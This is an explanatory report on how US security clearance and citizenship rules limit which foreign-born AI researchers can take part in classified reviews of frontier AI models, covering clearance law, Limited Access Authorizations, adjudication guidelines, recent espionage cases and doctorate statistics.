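# Foreign-born AI researchers and the supply of experts who can be cleared to review frontier AI

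## What a cleared review is and why citizenship matters to it

A cleared review is an outside examination of an AI developer's safety evidence in which some or all of the work is restricted to people with an active US security clearance. The United States grants clearances only to its citizens. Many leading AI researchers in the country come from abroad, and many of those have not become citizens, so a cleared review has fewer experts to draw on than a review under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The size of the shortfall depends on which parts of the evidence require a clearance.

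### Developers, frameworks and outside checks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The term has no single legal definition, but two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a rough revenue threshold. According to Lawfare, their provisions depend on annual revenue of $500 million or more.

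A safety framework is such a company's written commitment about dangerous capabilities. It lists the capabilities that worry the company (such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks), the tests that would reveal them in a model, and the protections the company will put in place if the tests find them. Anthropic dates its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023, and counted more than 16 companies with similar commitments by the time of the Paris AI summit in early 2025.

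Nearly all the evidence that a developer has kept to its framework is held by the company itself: test results, records of attempts to make the model misbehave, and accounts of how staff guard it against theft. Outsiders are asked to check because the same company chose the thresholds, ran the tests and earns money once the model is on sale. David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, raised the worry about developers policing themselves in AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, asked for mandatory tests by qualified third parties in four areas, which The Decoder lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wants a government agency with the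 power to block a model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

### What a clearance is

A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, defines three levels by the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Agencies also keep some material about particular intelligence sources, methods or programmes in compartments. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance can't see the material in a compartment until the agency that runs it grants access. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and much of the government's cyber work, expects its staff to hold Top Secret clearances with compartmented access, so an outside reviewer who works on NSA material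 may well need the same.

Under Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, a person can read a classified document only if they are eligible for access and the document's holder decides they have a need to know, meaning that they require that specific information for a government task. The order limits eligibility to US citizens. An agency can grant a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization for a single project, but this is not a clearance.

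People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency or a contractor approved for classified work must sponsor them for a job that requires access before the investigation can start. A professor who expects to be needed for a review next year cannot get herself cleared in the meantime.

### Classified material and company secrets

Most of a developer's safety evidence is not classified. Under the 2009 order, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and internal test logs are ordinarily trade secrets, which the company can show to a French citizen without a clearance under a nondisclosure agreement. Rules separate from clearance law can still keep foreigners out. In June 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a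 federal ban barred them from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Nuclear weapons are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers information about their design no matter who produces it, including private companies. Testing a model's output about bomb design can therefore require cleared people even if no agency supplied any of the material.

For other subjects, classified and unclassified evidence begin to mix when the government tests a model. Suppose a developer's file on a new model contains a hundred pages on the developer's own hacking tests and two pages of classified results from the NSA. All ten members of a review panel can read the hundred pages, but only those with a clearance and a need to know can read the other two. The whole panel then has to decide how far to trust a conclusion that rests partly on pages most of them have not seen. Such a review is cleared "in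 part", and this is probably the common case.

### Where classified work on AI models exists

Some of this work was under way before the summer of 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for developers that volunteer them. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements "support testing in classified environments". By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across government may take part. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations involved classified material.

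That number can't be inferred from a lack of published results. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials discussed reports that CAISI had been instructed to stop publishing its findings. But an agency can decline to publish a finding without classifying it, and an uncleared reviewer could still lawfully read it.

The larger step was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026. Under it, the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, had 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting the National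 Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

The same three bodies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who receive the model early. (Some press accounts, such as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), place the 30 days before public release, which is usually later.) The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

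The process is only partly voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post on X quoted by Breaking Defense that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the designation, because the NSA makes it using a benchmark the developer can neither see nor contest. His reading matches the text of the order.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which was later cut to 30. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who welcomed the cut, said that these are calendar days and that the framework is meant for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability, not for every new version, as Federal News Network reported in *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Under that plan, reviews would be short, infrequent and hard to schedule. A full Top Secret investigation usually takes months, so the reviewers have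 to be cleared before the model arrives.

### What the order requires of the people who run it

The text of the order sets no clearance level, citizenship rule or standard of technical skill for the people who build or run the benchmark. Its only hiring provision, which expands the government's Tech Force programme for cybersecurity specialists, is in the part about defending federal networks.

The citizenship rule applies because the process is classified. Under the 1995 order, anyone who sees the protected parts of the benchmark or a classified score needs a clearance and a need to know. They must therefore be a citizen, unless they have a Limited Access Authorization. Classifying the process was enough to keep other foreign researchers out of this testing of frontier models, without any official having to decide that they should be excluded.

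The voluntary framework may contain stricter rules. It is supposed to cover insider risk, so one would expect it to set conditions on who may handle an unreleased model. But three people told Axios that the White House planned to show the finished text only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and it was still unpublished in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is therefore not publicly known whether the framework adds a citizenship condition for work that is merely confidential, whether a trusted partner's staff need clearances, or whether a foreign government could be a partner.

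The programme's progress is also uncertain. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August. He named no companies, and Defense One, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), cautioned that his remarks did not show that the pre-release scheme was fully running. The testing programme does not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In October the NSA (2026) issued advice to organisations through a new Super Intelligence Security Center, jointly with a NIST centre that is probably CAISI under another name, so the names used in this area may change.

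Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) raises the possibility that developers without a clearance will not learn how their own models scored. An agency could avoid this by sharing an unclassified version. Otherwise, the engineer who best understands why a model did well on a hacking test could be a green-card holder who is not allowed to read the result.

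Another complaint is that nobody outside the responsible agencies checks the benchmark itself. The NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the verdict. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. The proposal would make the review more independent, but it would not open it to more nationalities, because assessors who handle the classified benchmark would need clearances too.

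### Other demand for reviewers in 2026

Voluntary commitments by technology companies, as well as the order, sent people looking for outside experts. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who examine its models while working inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, as the news agency ANI reported that month. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The text is 308 words long and, by AP's account, provides for safety protocols and internal monitoring teams but gives few details on how they should work. AP's earlier report on the signing also mentioned an external auditor and a board committee.

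As reported, neither the pledges nor the accord requires a clearance. An embedded evaluator or auditor would examine evidence that belongs to the company, so a nondisclosure agreement should be enough for most of it. But an evaluator would need a clearance to see any classified results the government has shared with the developer, for example to compare the company's own hacking tests with the NSA's score. Private auditors and the NSA also compete for the same people, since an expert who is cleared and experienced with frontier models is equally useful to both.

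### Six people and their status

Arguments about this subject go wrong when "foreign-born", "non-citizen" and "cannot be cleared" serve as synonyms. Six invented researchers show the differences.

- Mei is foreign-born. Her online biography gives her birthplace as Chengdu and her first degree as one from Beijing, and that is all anyone on the review knows about her. She may have become a US citizen since. Her birthplace does not settle whether she can hold a clearance.
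- Luca is a non-citizen. He works at a frontier developer on a temporary visa and knows its newest model as well as anyone alive. No agency can sponsor him for a clearance.
- Farah is a permanent resident. Export-control law does not count her as a foreign person, so her employer may be able to show her technology that it would need a licence to show Luca. For clearance purposes she is a non-citizen, exactly as he is.
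- Tomás is a naturalised citizen. He came from Argentina and took the oath in 2019. The law makes him eligible on the same terms as someone born in Ohio, though he still has to pass the investigation.
- Grace is clearable. She is a citizen, and nothing in her history is likely to trouble an investigator. She teaches at a university and has never had a sponsor, so she cannot open a classified file this month.
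- Daniel is cleared. He came from Seoul as a child, became a citizen at nineteen and holds an active Top Secret clearance at a national laboratory. He can begin once someone confirms his need to know and admits him to any compartment involved. Whether he has ever trained or tested a frontier model is another matter.

Five of the six are foreign-born, but the citizenship rule excludes only two of them for certain. The foreign-born share of the field therefore overstates how many experts the rule excludes. A count of citizens overstates how many are available, because it includes Grace, who could not take part in a review that starts next week.

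## Deciding who can be cleared

A security officer screening candidates for a cleared review first checks that each person's job requires classified access, and then that the person is a US citizen. The government investigates a person's history only after both checks. The citizenship check rules out Luca, who is on a temporary visa, within minutes. If Mei has become a citizen, the government will look into her family in Chengdu, and the outcome is uncertain.

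### Sponsorship and proof of citizenship

The citizenship rule in Executive Order 12968 applies to the whole executive branch. The order also requires an applicant's history to show, among other things, "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". It forbids discrimination by national origin, so an agency may not reject Tomás merely because he comes from Argentina.

Many outside reviewers would also come under the contractor rules in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. These rules apply to any company, university or institute that handles classified information for the government. The organisation itself needs government approval at a level at least as high as the material its staff will see.

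A contractor can request an eligibility decision only for its own employees and consultants, only when a classified contract makes their access essential, and only for the minimum number needed for the work. The rules forbid contractors from building up "a cache of cleared employees". A research institute therefore can't put twenty model evaluators through the process in case the NSA needs a few of them later. It can submit a request for a recruit who hasn't started work, provided it has made a written offer, the candidate has accepted in writing, and the job will begin within 45 days of a favourable decision.

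An agency can also hire an expert directly as its own consultant. The agency then decides eligibility under its own procedures. Executive Order 12968 still applies, but the contractor rules do not. This is probably the simpler route for a small panel of academics, because their universities may not be approved to handle classified work.

Applicants who claim citizenship must prove it with original or certified documents. A naturalisation certificate or a US passport, even an expired one, is enough. Applicants then fill in the long questionnaire for national security positions (the SF-86), give fingerprints and undergo an investigation. One tier of investigation covers Confidential and Secret access, and a deeper one covers Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

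While the investigation runs, the government may grant a citizen temporary eligibility, normally for no more than a year, if nothing adverse has come up. Non-citizens cannot receive it. Temporary eligibility could allow a review to go ahead at short notice, but it is an unreliable basis for a panel because the government can withdraw it without appeal and the agency that owns a compartment decides for itself whether to accept it.

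### The exception for non-citizens

Luca and Farah can see classified material only through an LAA. Executive Order 12968 lets an agency grant one to a person with special expertise if it has compelling reasons connected with its mission. The agency must be able to investigate the last ten years of the person's life, and it may not show them anything the government would withhold from their country of citizenship. Farah's green card helps her only in that she may have spent more of those ten years in the United States.

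Section 117.10(k) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors to make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified access, which is effectively a ban. The government may make exceptions in "rare circumstances", when a non-citizen has unique or unusual skills, a specific contract urgently needs those skills, and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available.

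The condition about citizens is the hardest one for an AI reviewer to meet. Luca may understand the newest model better than anyone else, but his sponsor has to show that no citizen could do the job, and plenty of citizens can run a hacking test. Grace counts against him too, because under the rule a citizen only has to be clearable. A sponsor could reply that someone who still needs a full investigation isn't "readily available" for a 30-day review. But Luca needs an investigation just as deep as hers.

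The employer makes the application, not the researcher. For Defense Department contracts it goes to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), and DCSA's *Limited Access Authorizations (LAA) for Non-U.S. Citizens* sets out the procedure:

1. The employer obtains a written decision from a disclosure official that the government may release the information to this person, or else an export licence from the State Department. The LAA does not itself authorise an export.
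2. The employer completes a standard form (DD Form 3134), and the senior official responsible for the contract endorses it.
3. The employer sends DCSA the form with proof of the person's foreign citizenship and any clearance certificate from their own country. DCSA also needs an approved technology control plan, which describes how the employer will keep the person away from everything outside the project.
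4. If DCSA approves the application, the person fills in the SF-86 and undergoes the deeper tier of investigation, the one for Top Secret, even though an LAA never goes above Secret. Someone who has lived abroad in the past ten years may owe further forms for each country.

Tully Legal, a law firm that represents applicants, gives an unofficial account of the process in *Gaining a Limited Access Authorization (LAA)*. It says security officials interview the candidate about relatives and contacts abroad, links to foreign governments, and how much they use their foreign citizenship. Counterintelligence staff may assess the risk before and after the background investigation. The employer must justify the arrangement again at least once a year, and a candidate whom the deciding official rejects cannot appeal. The firm adds that an agency official, rather than the company, often suggests an LAA,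 so anyone who wants Luca on a panel should first find an official who supports including him.

The authorisation lapses when its project ends, so Luca could not use it to review the next model. If he read a classified page outside the approved scope, DCSA would treat that as a compromise of classified information.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) cannot cover Top Secret information, nuclear weapons data, communications security information or intelligence information. It also cannot cover anything the US government has not approved for release to the person's own country, or most information supplied by other governments. It can cover NATO information only if the person comes from a member state and is working on a NATO contract.

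These exclusions probably close the NSA's benchmark to all non-citizens. Its classification level isn't public, but much of it is likely to be Top Secret or to count as intelligence information. CAISI's testing in classified environments is slightly more open to them. If the government ran a Secret test of how well a model attacks a certain kind of network, and was willing to share the results with Britain, it could in principle admit a British researcher. The disclosure decision would almost certainly exclude a Chinese citizen before any official considered her individually.

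DCSA's guidance doesn't give the number of Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) in force. The best indication of how many there are is the regulation's phrase "rare circumstances", so a staffing plan that depends on an LAA is risky.

### Foreign influence and foreign preference

Once citizenship is settled, officials called adjudicators weigh the results of the investigation against the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016. Most of the guidelines concern matters unrelated to national origin, such as debt, drug use, crime and dishonesty. Guideline B, on foreign influence, and Guideline C, on foreign preference, cause naturalised citizens the most difficulty.

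The contractor rules still referred to SEAD 4 in July 2026, as did the Energy Department's rules in August. The Energy Department's rules, in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, add "or successor directive", so new guidelines could take effect there without a change to the regulation. A security officer should check for revised guidelines before advising an applicant.

Under Guideline B, the adjudicator lists the relatives, friends, colleagues, business interests and property that an applicant has abroad, and considers whether any of them creates a heightened risk of pressure, manipulation or divided loyalty. The country matters a great deal, especially if its government is known to target Americans for sensitive information. Two applicants who have behaved identically can therefore get different results if one has a mother in Toronto and the other has a mother in Chengdu. The applicant's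 own birthplace plays no formal part. If a man from Ohio marries a woman from Chengdu, adjudicators presume that he feels some obligation to his in-laws there.

The guideline also describes what can outweigh the concern. An applicant may show that her relatives' positions make it unlikely that she would ever have to choose between them and the United States, or that her ties to the United States are so deep that she would choose it anyway. Casual and infrequent contact counts in her favour, as do foreign assets too small to give anyone a hold over her and a record of reporting foreign contacts promptly.

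AI researchers face some particular difficulties here. A researcher's former classmates may now train models at a Chinese laboratory, her published papers may have co-authors in Beijing, and a government talent programme may have approached her. None of this is improper, and much of it is ordinary in an open research field, but she has to be able to list and explain it all. Weekly calls to a parent are not "casual" contact, so she needs a better argument for those.

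Guideline C deals with acts that suggest an applicant prefers another country. Under SEAD 4, a second citizenship does not disqualify a US citizen, and neither does using the rights that go with it. Foreign involvement becomes a concern when it conflicts with US interests or the applicant conceals it. If Tomás still has an Argentine passport, he will probably be fine if he declares it, but he may be denied a clearance if he hides it. Some advice still in circulation is stricter because the guidelines before 2017 counted a current foreign passport against an applicant, and people often gave theirs up. Tully Legal says that dual citizens no longer face discrimination "at least in theory" but can still find the process difficult.

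After going through the guidelines, the adjudicator considers the person as a whole, including how long ago any troubling conduct took place and how likely it is to recur. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favour of national security, which makes a clearance decision unlike a trial. A researcher who has done nothing wrong can be refused clearance because of where her brother works, and a refusal does not mean that anyone thinks she is disloyal.

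### When an applicant contests a refusal

A contractor's employee who receives a preliminary refusal gets a written statement of reasons. She can answer it and have an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals decide the case, on paper or after a hearing. The losing side can go to an appeal board. The office publishes its decisions with names removed, and they are the best guide to how Guideline B works in practice.

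Under the principles in those decisions, close family abroad does not automatically disqualify an applicant, but even one relative can be enough to raise a security concern, which the applicant must then answer with evidence. Applicants whose immediate family live in a country hostile to the United States carry what the judges call a very heavy burden. Friendly states collect secrets too, so an engineer with parents in India must also address the concern, though she will usually find this easier than an engineer with parents in China.

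Suppose Mei has become a citizen and needs a Top Secret clearance. She has lived in the United States for eighteen years, and her husband and two children are citizens. She owns nothing in China. Her father, a retired schoolteacher, talks to her every Sunday, and her sister works for the provincial government. A judge could decide this either way. Her eighteen years of settled life might outweigh the concern about her father. Her sister is a harder problem, because she depends on the Chinese state for her salary and is within its reach. Mei's promise to report any approach and never give in will carry little weight, since nobody can test it in advance, but a record of reporting earlier contacts would help.

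An overall denial rate for clearances would be a poor guide to a foreign-born researcher's chances. It combines people refused over unpaid taxes with people refused over cousins in Shanghai. It also leaves out everyone whose employer expected a difficult case and sponsored somebody else. Employers' choices may well keep more naturalised experts out of a review than formal refusals do, since a firm in a hurry has every reason to sponsor whoever can be cleared fastest.

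### Nuclear weapons data

A reviewer needs a different kind of permission to see evidence about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act classes information about weapons design and the production of material for weapons as Restricted Data. The Energy Department decides which of its own staff and contractors may see this data by granting access authorisations. Of the two grades, Q requires the same depth of investigation as a Top Secret clearance, and L the same depth as a Secret clearance.

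The Energy Department applies Executive Order 12968 and SEAD 4 under title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, so its applicants face the same citizenship rule and questions about family as other clearance applicants. Applicants to the department can contest a refusal before an administrative judge, who must be a US citizen with a Q authorisation.

There are fewer ways around the rule for Restricted Data. An LAA cannot cover it, or the related category of Formerly Restricted Data, which despite its name is still classified and mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. Temporary eligibility is of little use as well, because the contractor rules require a final Secret decision before anyone sees Restricted Data. A clearance from another agency does not guarantee access either. The new agency can normally rely on an earlier investigation by another agency, which saves time, but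 whoever controls the nuclear data decides separately whether to grant access. A panel that will examine a model's answers about bomb design should therefore look first among people who already work on weapons at the national laboratories, although few of them are likely to have trained a frontier model.

### The argument for requiring citizenship

Britain's vetting system does not generally require applicants to be British, although some posts, especially in the intelligence agencies, are open only to nationals. Length of residence matters more, because investigators can check records from the years an applicant has lived in the country. Departments usually look for about five years' residence for Security Check, which covers regular work with secret material, and about ten for Developed Vetting, which covers regular work with top secret material, though a shorter stay does not always rule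 an applicant out. An Italian could therefore obtain a Security Check after fifteen years in London, but still be ineligible for any US clearance after fifteen years in San Francisco.

Defenders of the American rule usually begin with allegiance. A citizen owes loyalty only to the United States, or at least has sworn so at naturalisation, while a non-citizen owes it to another state. Some states require their citizens to act on that loyalty. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges citizens to support the work of its intelligence services. A foreign government can also put pressure on a researcher's parents or siblings, and American investigators can't interview a researcher's former neighbours in Chengdu.

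The points about relatives and records are true, but they don't support a citizenship rule in particular. Mei's father is as exposed to pressure after the citizenship oath as before it, and Guideline B deals with that risk. Whether someone's records can be verified depends on where they have lived. A Chinese citizen who arrived at fifteen may have twenty years of American records, while someone born in Ohio who spent the past decade in Shanghai has a large gap. The British approach addresses this problem more directly.

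Allegiance is a better argument, and its practical side deserves more attention than the oath. The threat of prison deters only people whom the courts can reach. A foreign national can go to his own country, which may refuse to send him back. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that US prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of helping Saudi officials try to identify the kingdom's critics. A jury convicted one, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. The other, Ali Alzabarah, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

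### Two engineers accused of taking AI secrets

The case that revived this argument in October 2026 also involves Saudi Arabia. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who is a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, OpenAI staff had found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Security staff later found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

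Prosecutors have since said that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. They also say that he frequently exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom. According to the filing, as described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI stock vested.

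These are allegations, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say the government has no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. The original complaint does not allege spying, and OpenAI has said it has no sign of improper access to its model weights, source code or customer data. A judge first kept him in custody, then released him on a $1 million bond. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reported that a trial was expected in January. Prosecutors want him back in custody because they consider him a flight risk, and the court scheduled a 3 December hearing on their request, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

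The case seems to support the citizenship rule, since Alfozan could not have held a clearance, but he may have been close to becoming a citizen. The defence says he had lived in the United States for fifteen years and had held a green card since 2020, according to a Fortune report relayed in UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. His naturalisation interview was set for 6 November, four weeks after the arrest. If nobody had found the recorder, he might soon have met the formal test for a clearance. Only the investigation could then have stopped him from getting one, and close contact with a foreign royal family and an offer of work from abroad are what Guideline B is meant to bring out.

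In the other case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than two thousand pages about the chips and software Google uses to train large models, mostly between May 2022 and April 2023. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how, during this period, he was discussing a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founding another.

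On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions from the January verdict. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. Like Alfozan, Ding was ineligible for a clearance. He is a Chinese national and has been a permanent resident since 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

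The rest of the case looks like commercial theft by a man who wanted to start a business. He did not tell Google about either Chinese company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was in the office while he was promoting his own company in China. A nationality rule would have kept him away from the files, but so would an effective rule against undisclosed outside jobs, which would also apply to Americans.

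Both men worked among company secrets, which clearance law does not protect. Some people want similar scrutiny of those who handle such secrets. According to Mint, Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News that a spy can do harm without stealing a whole model, because a company's plans and partnerships are also valuable. Her point is fair when applied to the recordings Alfozan allegedly made, but it concerns how developers vet their own staff rather than who may hold a clearance.

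### Whether conduct is a better test

Citizens also betray secrets. Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, took more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area. According to the Justice Department, the files included designs for detecting nuclear missile launches, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Abouammo, whom the jury convicted in the Twitter case, is a US citizen. Three others were Americans by birth and held the highest clearances. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI did enormous damage as spies for Moscow, and Jack Teixeira, a young air guardsman, posted secret documents in an online chat group.

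Lists like this are weak evidence about whether non-citizens are a greater risk than citizens. Almost everyone with access to classified information is a citizen, so almost everyone who leaks it will be one, whatever the true risk from non-citizens. A fair comparison would need the rate of betrayal among non-citizens with similar access, but LAA holders are probably too few and too carefully chosen for a reliable estimate. The cases do show that citizenship is not enough to establish that someone can be trusted, which is why the government investigates citizens too.

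The critics' better argument is that the warning signs in these cases were conduct and contacts. Ding hid a second job. Alfozan, if the prosecutors are right, kept searching for details of meetings unrelated to his work. An agency that checked for such signs directly could admit a Canadian who had lived in California for fifteen years without incident, and still turn away an American with a secret employer in Shenzhen.

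This approach is weak because it depends on somebody noticing misconduct. Google employed Ding for more than a year and a half after he began copying files. Alfozan allegedly recorded dozens of meetings before a routine check found his device. A citizenship rule works from the first day and requires no monitoring, but it excludes many harmless people along with the dangerous ones.

The case for that exclusion depends on the material. For intelligence sources, it is reasonable to accept the loss of some good reviewers, because one leak can get people killed and the leaker may escape abroad. The case is much weaker for a Secret-level test result that the government would readily show to British or Canadian officials, since withholding it from a British or Canadian scientist who has lived in California for fifteen years protects very little. The LAA exists for roughly this situation, but it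 requires that no citizen be available, which makes it nearly useless for a subject in which some citizen can nearly always do the work, even if less well.

The table assumes that each applicant has a sponsor, a need to know and an otherwise clean record. The outcomes are judgements based on the rules, because no published clearance rates cover these exact groups.

| Applicant | What is open to them | What the decision turns on | Likely outcome |
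|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher on a temporary visa | LAA only | Whether a citizen could do the work, and whether the government would release the material to the person's country | No access, except in rare cases |
| Permanent resident | LAA only | The same, though ten years of US records are easier to check | No access, except in rare cases |
| Naturalised citizen with parents in a friendly country | Clearance | Full disclosure and settled life in the United States | Approval, perhaps after extra questions |
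| Naturalised citizen with parents or siblings in China | Clearance | The relatives' jobs, frequency of contact and depth of US ties | Uncertain, with a real chance of refusal |
| Dual citizen who hid a foreign passport or employer | Clearance | The concealment, more than the foreign tie | Probable refusal |
| US-born citizen with no close foreign ties | Clearance | Finances, drug use, honesty and personal conduct | Approval |

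## Measuring how much of the field is foreign-born

The citizenship rule excludes Luca and Farah and leaves Tomás eligible, but most published counts of foreign AI researchers group all three together. The people who compile these counts rarely know researchers' citizenship, so they use public information, usually the country of a first degree or a line in an online biography. Their estimates of the foreign-born share range from about half to three-quarters. The share without citizenship is lower, about half the foreign-born share among people with American doctorates in computing who work in the United States. The gap between the two shares is small for recent graduates and probably very wide for senior researchers.

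### New doctorates

American universities awarded 2,595 research doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, published by the National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Temporary visa holders earned 57.7% of them, citizens and permanent residents earned 37.1%, and the status of the remaining 5.1% is unknown. Among graduates whose status is known, 61% held temporary visas. The figures come from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which the center sends every year to everyone who completes a research doctorate in the country.

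None of those visa holders was eligible for a clearance on graduation day, so this figure needs no conversion. It understates how many graduates were barred, because the center counts permanent residents with citizens. Someone who finished on a student visa in 2024 needs a green card and then, in most cases, five years of permanent residence before applying for citizenship, so few of these graduates will be eligible for a clearance before about 2030.

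The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics also has a field called "artificial intelligence", which seems to be what a review organiser would want to count. *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status* lists 295 doctorates in that field in 2024. Temporary visa holders earned 190 of them, and citizens and permanent residents together earned 97, which leaves 8 recipients of unknown status. The headings are easy to misread because the columns after the 97 divide people by ethnicity and race. Those columns cover only citizens and permanent residents, and they add up to 97 for artificial intelligence, so 97 is the total for both groups.

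Quoting 97 as the country's yearly supply of new AI doctorates who could be cleared would be wrong, because the number includes some green-card holders and, more seriously, leaves out most of the people who wrote a thesis on machine learning. The center files many of them under other fields. It lists "Data mining and machine learning" separately, among the multidisciplinary sciences, and may well count a thesis on training language models as computer science, electrical engineering or statistics.

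| Field of doctorate, 2024 | All recipients | Temporary visa holders | Citizens and permanent residents | Share on temporary visas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 295 | 190 | 97 | 64% |
| Data mining and machine learning | 220 | 155 | 58 | 70% |
| Computer science | 1,772 | 1,025 | 655 | 58% |
| Electrical and computer engineering | 2,022 | 1,311 | 600 | 65% |
| Statistics | 641 | 421 | 197 | 66% |

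Searching the text of dissertations, instead of relying on field labels, gives some idea of how many people the AI label misses. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) used career records of 1,757 people who completed doctorates at twenty leading American universities between 2014 and 2018, identified by a search of dissertations for AI terms such as "random forest" and "autonomous vehicles". Only 406 came from computer science departments, while 782 came from engineering, 146 from mathematics and 85 from medicine. The total works out to about 350 AI dissertations a year from twenty universities, before the boom in generative AI, compared with 295 for the whole country under the official label in 2024.

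The choice of label affects the share less than the count. In every field in the table, people on temporary visas earned between 58% and 70% of new doctorates.

### Senior researchers

The usual figure for established researchers is 70%. It comes from a 2023 study in which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that at least 152 of 217 leading US-based authors were "foreign-born or foreign-educated".

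CSET started from AI papers that authors at American institutions published between 2010 and 2021. It listed the hundred researchers with the most papers, the hundred with the most citations and the hundred with the highest h-index. An h-index of 40 means that 40 of a researcher's papers have at least 40 citations each. The lists overlapped and contained 217 different people. The foreign share was similar on all three, at 71 of the hundred most published, 69 of the most cited and 77 of those with the highest h-index.

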